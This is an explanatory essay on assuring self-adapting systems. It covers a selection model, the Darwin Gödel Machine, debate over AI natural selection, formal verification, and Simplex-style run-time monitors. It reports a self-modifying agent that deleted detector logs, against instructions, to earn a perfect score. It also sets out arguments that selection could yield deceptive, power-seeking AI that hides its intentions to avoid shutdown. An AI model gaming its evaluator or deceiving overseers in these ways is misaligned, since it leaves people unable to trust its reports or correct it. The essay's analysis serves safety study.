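*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three ways a population can adapt. In each generation, every individual takes action a or b, and only one of these succeeds, the same one for everyone. Individuals that choose it have m offspring each, and the others have none.

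Let p be the probability that a succeeds, and f the fraction of a lineage that chooses it. The lineage grows by a factor of mf if a succeeds and m(1 − f) if b does. The average logarithm of this factor gives its growth rate:

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is largest when f = p, so a lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to each action's probability of success. If every member chooses a, the lineage dies out the first time b succeeds. A fleet whose systems all run the same update faces much the same risk.

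The division that is best for the lineage's growth is not the safest for its members. If p is 0.6, 40 per cent of the best-adapted lineage leave no offspring when a succeeds and 60 per cent leave none when b does, which averages 48 per cent. An individual that always chose a would fail only 40 per cent of the time.

Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a lineage is by the growth it loses in each generation compared with the best possible behaviour:

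R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Near the optimum, the lost growth R is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between f and p, so reducing R to 1 per cent of its starting value means reducing the distance to about a tenth of its own.

In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new optimal way, with f = 0.60. The others still have f = 0.40 and lose growth of 0.081 per generation, which means that they multiply about 8 per cent less than they could. The population can adapt in three ways:

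- **Selection alone.** Both lineages keep their behaviour, and the population improves only as the better-adapted lineage becomes a larger share of it.
- **Inherited learning.** In each generation, the badly adapted lineage also closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and 0.60, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Self-directed search.** Before this learning, the badly adapted lineage generates a variant of its behaviour that closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from nothing to half. If it generates several variants, an external evaluator picks the one closest to 0.60.

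The table gives the average number of generations that each took in 200,000 simulations, with one variant per generation in the search.

| Lost growth remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Self-directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Selection is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts so small. It gains about 8 per cent on the other lineage in each generation, so it takes about 114 generations just to reach equal numbers. Learning doesn't require one lineage to replace another. After 22 generations, about a tenth of the gap (0.9²²) remains. Searching with ten variants per generation instead of one reduces the time to reach 1 per cent from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

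This ranking depends on how fast the lineage learns. If learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, it takes 223 generations, which is slower than selection. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction. A real system's search would produce harmful changes too, and some of them could destroy the system.

The figure for selection also depends on the assumption that a correctly adapted lineage already exists. The model has no mutation, so if no lineage has the right behaviour at the start, selection cannot introduce it.

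### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. The true optimum is still 0.60, and survival and reproduction still depend on it, but the search and the learning now move towards a different value. They prove that the lineage approaches the wrong target just as fast as it would have approached the right one. Generating more variants only makes the lineage reach the wrong target sooner.

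Suppose the wrong target is 0.55. By the evaluator's measure, the lineage's lost growth shrinks at a long-run rate of 0.824 per generation, so the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

log 100 / 0.824 ≈ 6 generations

The distance to 0.55 shrinks about tenfold in that time, and anyone who sees only the evaluator's scores will conclude that adaptation has nearly finished. The lineage's true lost growth never reaches zero. It settles at

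0.6 log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0051

per generation. Selection can still correct the population, because the small lineage at 0.60 grows slightly faster than the one at 0.55 and eventually replaces it. The population's true lost growth shrinks at twice the difference, or about 0.0102 per generation, so a hundredfold fall takes

log 100 / 0.0102 ≈ 450 generations

This figure applies only once the correct lineage has become common. If that lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it first needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach equal numbers.

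The correction is slow because the error is small. A target of 0.55 removes about 94 per cent of the original loss, which many engineers would consider a success. A target of 0.30 would leave the lineage worse off than if it had never adapted, with a loss of 0.192 per generation instead of 0.081. Selection would also act much faster, cutting the population's loss a hundredfold in about 12 generations at the long-run rate. Selection is therefore slowest to correct small errors, which can still kill people in a safety-critical system.

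In every case, the lineage with the wrong target does not recover, and the population improves only because another lineage replaces it. A single aircraft has no correctly adapted lineage to take over. In the model's terms, the correct lineage's share is zero, which makes the error permanent, so someone outside the system has to notice that the target is wrong.

Selection in the model also corrects towards growth, which Lo and Zhao use to represent how well a system does what its developers intend. But growth can be unsafe, as it is in a tumour. If people mostly copy the most useful or flattering AI systems, selection on real outcomes would not necessarily correct an unsafe evaluator.

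Extensive search can be very valuable when there is a sound way to check the results. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents searched for a solution and found one in 88 hours. They then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Wrong attempts only used up computing time. Few safety-critical systems have such a reliable evaluator or such harmless failures.

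### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some AI systems combine self-modification with selection. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps a growing population of versions. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead.

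Their system starts with one coding agent, whose language model stays fixed throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
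4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, and otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose between them. Keeping the archive helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents. A comparison system that always modified its latest version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

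Some of the measured gain came from selection on a small sample. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. Much of the improvement was still real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

The system meets Lewontin's conditions because it has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Unlike in natural selection, each parent deliberately designs its changes, and people chose the benchmark used to score the agents. Unlike a failure in a self-adapting aircraft, a broken agent affected nobody. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and researchers monitored their changes. The agents also could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

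Even so, one agent satisfied its evaluator without fixing the fault. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to stop a language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. They scored each agent with a detector that relied on records produced by the agent's own code. One agent removed these records, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the false claims continued. It received a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. Another agent reduced the false claims without cheating but scored only 1.67 out of 2.

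The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent the cheating, because the evidence still came from the agents. The archive kept both agents, and the parent selection rule favoured the dishonest one because it scored higher. The researchers discovered the problem by examining what the agent had changed.

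Some other systems lack features that made this one easy to contain. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Such an agent is more like the self-adapting aircraft, because its failed changes can affect real work.

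### Does AI development resemble natural selection?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI development as a whole and make it more dangerous. In Boudry and Friederich's account of his argument, AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many of them, they differ, developers copy features from one to the next, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions that allow altruism, such as kinship and reciprocity, are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people. He expects competition to push companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which he thinks will be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. This could happen quickly, because AI generations can be very short.

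Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too minimal to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The important difference is whether selection is blind or controlled by someone with foresight. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is a better comparison.

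They also deny that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by customers who wanted safe flights. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand. But breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics, and their selection was still deliberate, even though it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

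Hendrycks anticipates that an AI system might understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out deception from other causes. For example, a system with an unselfish goal might hide its intentions if it expected people to shut it down before it achieved that goal. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this other argument aside.

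Boudry and Friederich's account fits current AI development better but offers limited reassurance. They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could deliberately breed lethal machines. People can also select a harmful trait by accident, as OpenAI did when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because users had liked it. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

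Self-adaptation can weaken human control well before that point. When an agent decides which skills to keep, and developers later train a new model on its work, the agent has made some of the choices a breeder would make. The developers can still reject the new model, but only if they can detect what is wrong with it.

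## Proving limits on adaptation before operation

An aircraft cannot safely find a working version of itself by trial and error, because one bad version could destroy it. Engineers would therefore like to rule out the dangerous versions before it flies. They cannot examine the versions one at a time if there are infinitely many, but they can sometimes prove something about all of them together. Such a proof has to cover every behaviour that adaptation could reach, whereas a proof about a non-adaptive system has to cover only one fixed behaviour.

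Engineers can try to prove that the system stays stable while it adapts, that its parameters never leave a safe set, or that every configuration it may choose meets its requirements. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the system, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

### Stability and safe ranges

The earlier Lyapunov argument for the made-up aircraft covered one adaptation rule, but a similar argument can cover many rules at once. It needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the system is in its target state, positive in every other state, and always falling until the system reaches the target.

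Without the aircraft's lags and its steady push, the error x follows dx/dt = (1 − k)x, where k is the gain. Take V = x² and suppose that k never falls below 2. Then

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2(1 − k)x² ≤ −2V

V therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t), and the error at least as fast as e^(−t). An error of 1 degree falls below 0.05 degrees in three seconds. This calculation does not depend on how k changes, so a one-line rule, a neural network or a random number generator could set the gain. To guarantee this rate, engineers need to verify only the limit on k, not the learning itself.

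The proof also covers a push that never exceeds D degrees per second. V still falls whenever the error is larger than D degrees, so the error eventually stays within about D degrees.

Keeping the gain within limits is easy. Suppose the engineers choose a range from 2 to 12 and end every update with the line

k ← min(12, max(2, k))

If k starts in the range, it can never leave. As with the gain ceiling described earlier, the difficult part is knowing which gains are safe.

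Real control loops have more than one variable, so changing the gain can make them unstable even if every fixed gain in the range is stable. A playground swing comes to rest if the child on it stays seated or stays standing, but it goes higher if the child alternates between the two at the right moments. An adaptive controller can similarly amplify an oscillation by changing its gain in time with it. Engineers therefore look for one Lyapunov function that falls for every gain in the range, which is harder to find than a separate function for each gain and may not exist.

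The one-variable proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Suppose a computer instead measures the error five times a second and holds its command steady in between. Over each interval, the error is multiplied by

e^0.2 − k(e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 1.22 − 0.22k

At k = 12 this is about −1.4, so every correction overshoots and leaves a larger error in the opposite direction. The error grows about sixfold each second, at a gain that was proved safe. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes a faster computer than the aircraft has. In their 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues give linear behaviour and continuous time as examples of assumptions that developers should state and validate, and they recommend discrete-time models for digital controllers.

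### When there is something to revert to

The protection a range gives depends on what the adaptive parameter does. Suppose a controller estimates an aircraft's weight to choose the most economical speed, and engineers have shown that any estimate between 60 and 80 tonnes is safe to use. An estimate of 95 tonnes means the learning has failed. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that in such cases a monitor can replace the estimate with a fixed value, such as 70 tonnes, the middle of the range. The engineers also have to show that the sudden jump from 95 to 70 does not itself upset the aircraft.

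The risk is greater if the controller uses an estimate to calculate its gains. An error within the permitted range then reduces the stability margin as well as fuel economy, and the jump to a fixed value is more likely to be dangerous.

A controller that reconfigures itself after damage may have no safe range to stay within and no usable settings to revert to, because its old gains were set for an aircraft with an intact tail. The study concludes that the case for such a controller may rest entirely on analysis done before deployment, but notes that this kind of adaptation may be the only way to keep a badly changed aircraft stable. Proof in advance is weakest where adaptation could be most valuable, because engineers have to describe the damage before it happens.

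### An adaptive controller and the airborne software standard

Wilkinson and colleagues also examined whether an adaptive controller could meet DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its predecessor DO-178B. They found adaptive systems too varied to assess in general, so they constructed one representative flight controller. It calculates new parameters by comparing the aircraft's response with an expected one, but uses them only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a signal that a component has failed. They left out genetic algorithms and programs that rewrite themselves, which looked extremely hard to model.

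The work began with two safety requirements. The parameters had to stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and the control error had to converge to almost zero.

Under DO-178C, developers refine the system's requirements into increasingly detailed software requirements and then into code. At each level, they show that the software does what the level above requires and nothing else. The team identified which of the standard's objectives adaptation makes harder to meet. The main ones are below.

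| Objective | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Requirements describe all of the software's behaviour | The behaviour depends on what the controller has learned |
| Each test has a correct expected result | The right output depends on learned values that testers may not know |
| Tests cover the requirements | Nobody can test every combination of input and learned value |
| Tests exercise the structure of the code | The same code behaves differently with different learned values |
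| The software never exceeds its time and memory limits | Learning makes the worst case harder to find |

The fourth difficulty, which is easy to overlook, is measuring how thoroughly an adaptive controller has been tested. Testers of ordinary software measure how many of the program's statements and decisions their tests have exercised. But an adaptive controller runs the same lines whether its gain is 3 or 11, so a test at a gain of 3 can exercise every line without showing how the controller behaves at 11.

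Other objectives, such as following coding standards and keeping parts of the software from interfering with each other, looked no harder to meet than usual. The controller was also deterministic, so anyone who knew its starting state, including the learned values, could in principle predict its output.

The team recommended relying less on tests and more on formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a program can do. To make this manageable, they wanted to sort the infinitely many learned values into a few groups whose members behave alike, and to measure how much of the range a set of checks had covered, but they knew of no technique for either.

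The study's main conclusion was that developers must argue for safety at the level of the whole system. Programmers can implement the requirement "keep the gain between 2 and 12" and prove that the code obeys it, but whether that range is safe depends on the airframe, the actuators and the sensors, so inspecting the software cannot settle it. The study therefore recommended writing a safety case first, deriving system requirements from it, and only then applying the software standard. It described the difficulty of testing as "insuperable unless guided by analysis", but said that developers could follow this approach without major changes to the regulations.

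This study was done on paper and did not put a controller through certification. The team ran out of resources before finishing its table of objectives. It recommended a trial on a real adaptive system as a next step.

### ENTRUST: checking configurations during operation

If a system has a limited number of possible configurations, engineers can aim to check every one. They may still lack some of the facts before operation, such as how fast a sensor will be working next week. ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, therefore splits the proof into a part that engineers complete in advance and a part that the system completes while running. In the case of their underwater vehicle, it has seven stages:

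1. Engineers model the adaptation loop as a set of states and timed transitions. They also model the sensors as a Markov chain, which moves between states at given rates or probabilities, and leave blanks for values that they cannot yet know.
2. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, examines the loop. It confirms that the loop never gets stuck, that every analysis the loop starts eventually finishes, and that the vehicle will stop if an analysis takes more than two seconds.
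3. The engineers put this evidence into an assurance case and leave placeholders for the rest.
4. They load the verified model of the loop into an interpreter that runs it directly, so that nobody can introduce errors by translating it into code.
5. They deploy the vehicle at zero speed with its sensors off, a configuration they already know to be safe.
6. During the mission, the loop fills in the blanks with measured values. A probabilistic model checker called PRISM then calculates how many accurate measurements each configuration would yield and how much energy it would use.
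7. The system adds the results for the chosen configuration to the assurance case.

In one simulated mission, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with its second and third sensors on, each taking four readings a second. The third sensor then slowed to one reading a second. At that speed the vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, in which the two sensors would together take only about 18 readings, fewer than the required 20 even if all were accurate. PRISM checked 147 configurations, covering 21 speeds and seven combinations of sensors, and the controller chose the acceptable one with the lowest value of its cost function.

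The table shows its response to three faults, with the number of measurements that a vehicle stuck in the original configuration would have taken.

| Fault | New configuration | Measurements per 10 m without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| Sensor 2 slows down | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow down | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s | 7 |

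Running all three sensors all the time would have produced enough measurements but used too much energy. The team also randomly varied the sensors' energy use and the cost weights in 30 experiments for each of four vehicle sizes. The controller found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

The second test system was a currency-trading service that chooses between two suppliers for each of six functions, giving 64 possible configurations. It must complete at least 90 per cent of its runs successfully, with a total response time of at most five seconds. When the reliability of one supplier of market data fell from 97.6 to 90 per cent, the system switched to a more expensive supplier whose reliability was 99.5 per cent. If the system finds no acceptable configuration within two seconds, it places no order.

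The checks before deployment took at most 12 minutes for each property. Those during operation took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. But checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. With six sensors instead of three, the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations. Calinescu and colleagues considered this version of ENTRUST suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations and suggested faster checking methods for larger ones. This version is therefore far from able to check a neural network whose weights can take any value.

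The guarantee depends on the model of the sensors and on the measurements used to set its parameters. In the vehicle example, the loop reacts only to changes in the sensors' reading rates. Suppose algae grow over two sensors, so that only a third of their readings are accurate, but they still take four readings a second. The vehicle would collect fewer than 10 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, but PRISM would still approve the configuration because its model would contain the old accuracy. Calinescu and colleagues state that they assume the vehicle itself and its requirements are correct, and they tested only simulated faults of kinds that the models could represent.

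### Assurance cases that change with the system

The main claims in ENTRUST's assurance case are that the current configuration meets the requirements and that the controller will find another suitable one if something changes. Before the mission, the engineers can support the rule about stopping the vehicle, because it holds in every configuration. The claim about 20 measurements needs new evidence each time the configuration changes. The system keeps earlier versions of the assurance case, so an investigator could later see why it chose a particular speed. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that a human operator could use the updated case to decide whether to approve a major reconfiguration.

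An assurance case that a system completes for itself is only partly an external check. People set the requirements, and adaptation cannot alter them or the model checker. But the evidence comes from the vehicle's own sensors, and nobody outside the vehicle reviews that evidence before a change takes effect unless an operator has to approve the change. Updating the case also cannot reveal a missing requirement. If the engineers never considered divers, every version of the case will omit them and still count as complete.

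*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes returning doubtful claims to people. It describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slowing down if radiation passes one threshold and halting if it passes a higher one. When the robot's formal requirements or the results from the model checker PRISM change, a software tool rewrites the corresponding parts of the assurance case. Engineers link the results of a second model checker by hand.

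The framework also assigns each claim a confidence score during operation. If the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the system would reopen the claim for review. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far put only the design stage into practice, so it is not yet known whether the scores would lead the system to reopen the right claims in time.

### Conditions outside the plan

A configuration that passed every check before deployment may be unsafe in conditions that the engineers did not plan for. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) try to extend formal guarantees to such conditions in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. Their method, SAVE, describes the world as a limited set of situations. In their example of an autonomous ship, a situation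 combines the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) with the time to the nearest possible collision (short or long), which makes 18 situations.

Tests before deployment give the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. At sea, the ship updates these probabilities from experience, and PRISM recalculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If the chance is too high, SAVE finds the most dangerous situation and changes the controller so that the ship stops there. This process repeats until the model meets the limits or too many situations have become stopping points. In the case study, stopping means a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

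Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants of a simplified simulation in which random disturbances altered the probabilities. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in every variant, while SAVE met the limits in 14, with at most four situations as stopping points.

The limits were very loose, however. The chance of a near-catastrophic collision within 50 situations had to be below 95 per cent, and the chance of having too little time to react had to be below 99 per cent. If the risk were the same in every situation, a 95 per cent chance over 50 situations would mean about 5.8 per cent in each. In several variants, the disturbances had raised the chance above 99.9 per cent, so SAVE could meet the limits and still leave the ship unsafe. The experiment shows that the method can find and remove the worst situations in a model, but Vázquez and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

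The guarantee also assumes that unplanned conditions change only the probabilities of situations already in the model. Suppose the ship meets two vessels with a tow cable between them. None of the 18 situations includes a cable, so the model might record low traffic and plenty of time. The ship would then sail into the cable, even though the formal guarantee still held. Even when the model has the right situations, the ship needs time to learn the new probabilities. At a risk of 5.8 per cent per situation, there is a 55 per cent chance that the first ten situations will pass without a near collision. The ship must also be able to stop safely, which is doubtful if another vessel is close behind.

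### The Gödel machine

The methods so far restrict what adaptation may do. The Gödel machine, the theoretical program that gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name, may rewrite any part of its own software if it can first prove the benefit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave it an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher to start with. The searcher tries out pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof about it, until it proves a statement of the form

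u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

Here u is the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof shows that the machine should not wait. The program then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Schmidhuber proves that such a change is the best available in this sense, provided that the axioms the machine reasons from are consistent. These axioms describe its hardware, initial software, environment and goal.

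A machine can easily prove that a rewrite of its own code is worthwhile if the rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install. It doesn't need to calculate the utility of installing or rejecting the rewrite. Proving that a new aircraft control law is worthwhile is much harder, because the proof has to cover the rest of the aircraft's life, including turbulence, worn parts and later rewrites. Better theorem-proving software can find proofs faster, but it cannot supply a correct description of turbulence.

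Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can prove, because any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one.

A related difficulty arises when a system must verify its successor's reasoning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, known as the Löbian obstacle. A system can prove that its successor's logic is consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. If every system in a series had to prove this about its successor, each would therefore be able to prove less than the one before it.

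A change can be provably beneficial and still be unsafe. Suppose an aircraft's present controller earns a reward of 100 on every flight. A new one would earn 110 but crash on 1 per cent of flights, earning nothing. Its expected reward is 0.99 × 110 = 108.9, so a machine that maximises expected reward could prove that it should switch. The designer could add a large penalty for crashes, or use worst-case reward, which Schmidhuber's framework allows. Either way, the protection comes from the goal the designer sets, and the proof does not cover hazards that the goal omits.

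The machine may even change its goal, if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. It may also delete its proof searcher if it can earn more reward without it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the idea to another model of self-improvement, instead supplies the axioms and the utility function from outside as read-only data. Somebody still has to write this external criterion correctly.

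The axioms about the world can fail in the same way as the assumptions behind a Lyapunov proof. Suppose the made-up aircraft were a Gödel machine whose axioms included the steady push but left out the lags in its electronics and hydraulics. It could prove that raising the gain from 6 to 20 would reduce its error from 0.2 to about 0.05 degrees. The proof would be valid, but with those lags the aircraft becomes unstable above a gain of 16.2. Axioms that allowed for unknown lags would block this proof, but they would also block proofs of many safe changes.

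## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

Engineers who cannot prove that an adaptive controller will behave well may still be able to prove that another controller will take over in time. Run-time assurance combines an unverified controller, which normally controls the system, with a monitor and a simpler, verified fallback controller, which takes over when the monitor triggers it. The proof covers only the monitor and the fallback controller, neither of which adapts. Engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when the unverified controller changes, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. This makes the method attractive for a system that changes itself.

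### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for run-time assurance began as a way to upgrade software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a better way to run a process, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Extra computers running the same program do not solve this problem. If three computers vote on each output, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, while upgrading two lets any bug in the new version win the vote.

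The Simplex architecture lets a new program run the plant while a trusted one stands by. The two programs can give different outputs, as long as both meet the safety requirements when they work correctly.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items through a routine that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. They then check the order in a single pass and use the slow program if the list is wrong or late, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

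A flight controller's commands are harder to check than a list, because the correct command may not be known. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command only if it might take the aircraft beyond the point where the simple controller can keep it stable. Other commands go through, even if they are wrong. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the range that the secondary controller could handle.

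The unverified component can also be a person. After surgery, a patient may control a morphine pump with a button, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

### A braking example

A monitor has to act at the edge of the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the safety rule. A system can leave this set before it breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

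Suppose a learning controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s², the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² at most, and the monitor makes one decision every 0.1 seconds. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a suitable test: work out what would happen if the unverified controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the safety controller then took over for good. With speed v, interval T, greatest acceleration a and braking b, the learner may stay in charge only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

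d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers in the next interval at full acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

| | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Next 0.1 s at full acceleration | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Stopping from 20.3 m/s | 41.2 m | 68.7 m |
| Fallback must take over nearer than | 43.2 m | 70.7 m |

The only property of the learner in the formula is its acceleration limit, which comes from the engine, so 43.2 m would still be enough on a dry road even if the learner had rewritten itself.

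The guarantee does depend on the brakes delivering 5 m/s². If the monitor keeps using a switching distance of 43.2 m when the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. Always using 70.7 m would prevent this, but on dry roads the fallback controller would take over 27.5 m sooner than necessary. Engineers could add a sensor that detects wet roads, but the guarantee would then depend on that sensor. The learner can also overheat the brakes, which may then no longer deliver 5 m/s².

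*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses that the monitor and the safety controller must run in every control cycle. If the monitor misses a cycle, the learner has 0.2 seconds before the next decision, and the necessary distance on a dry road rises to 46.5 m.

The car's safe set needs only two variables, speed and distance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation needed to calculate such sets on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Engineers can instead have the monitor simulate the fallback controller from the current state, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise. With either method, engineers usually leave a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, which shrinks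 the set of recoverable states according to how fast the system can move and how long each step lasts.

### Switches, shields and barrier functions

A Simplex monitor works as a switch, so at 43.2 m it transfers control from the learner to the fallback controller, which brakes fully. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is moving at 19.5 m/s and is 41.23 m from the obstacle. The threshold at that speed is 41.17 m, so the monitor could immediately return control to the learner, which might accelerate and trigger the switch again. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out actuators and alarms passengers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback controller in charge until the system meets a separate release condition, such as having stopped.

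The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a latched switch whose unverified controller is usually a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

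A shield leaves the learner in control but blocks its unsafe actions. At 42.5 m from the obstacle, accelerating is unsafe because it needs 43.2 m, but holding a steady speed needs only 42.0 m. A shield would forbid acceleration and let the learner choose among the remaining actions. Engineers use these names loosely, and Sha's version of Simplex also examines individual commands. Hobbs and colleagues mention shields mainly as protection while a reinforcement learner is training.

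A barrier function makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. It is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. For the car, one choice is the spare distance h = d − v²/(2b). The filter lets h shrink only at a limited rate,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where the designer chooses α. If u is the acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

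With α = 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s on a dry road, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 3 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 60 m | 0 |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 50 m, the filter substitutes −2.5 m/s², the nearest permitted value. The car slows earlier than it would with a switch, but more gently. A larger α would let it come closer before the filter intervened. (The formula assumes continuous correction, so a computer that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.)

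Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters avoid chatter but need more computation. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the reasons to prefer Simplex to safety filters, so whether a filter avoids chatter probably depends on how engineers implement it.

### Monitors that estimate whether to trust the learner

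Switches, shields and barrier functions all check what the system is about to do. Researchers working on neural flight controllers also developed monitors that check the learning.

A stability monitor tracks a quantity, similar to a Lyapunov function, that measures how badly the network's internal model fits incoming data. Damage to the aircraft makes this quantity jump, and successful learning should then bring it down. If it keeps growing or oscillating, the learning may be diverging. A confidence measure is more like an error bar on the network's current output, which widens when the network has little relevant data. The two can conflict, for example when the network is settling steadily at a flight speed for which it has hardly any data.

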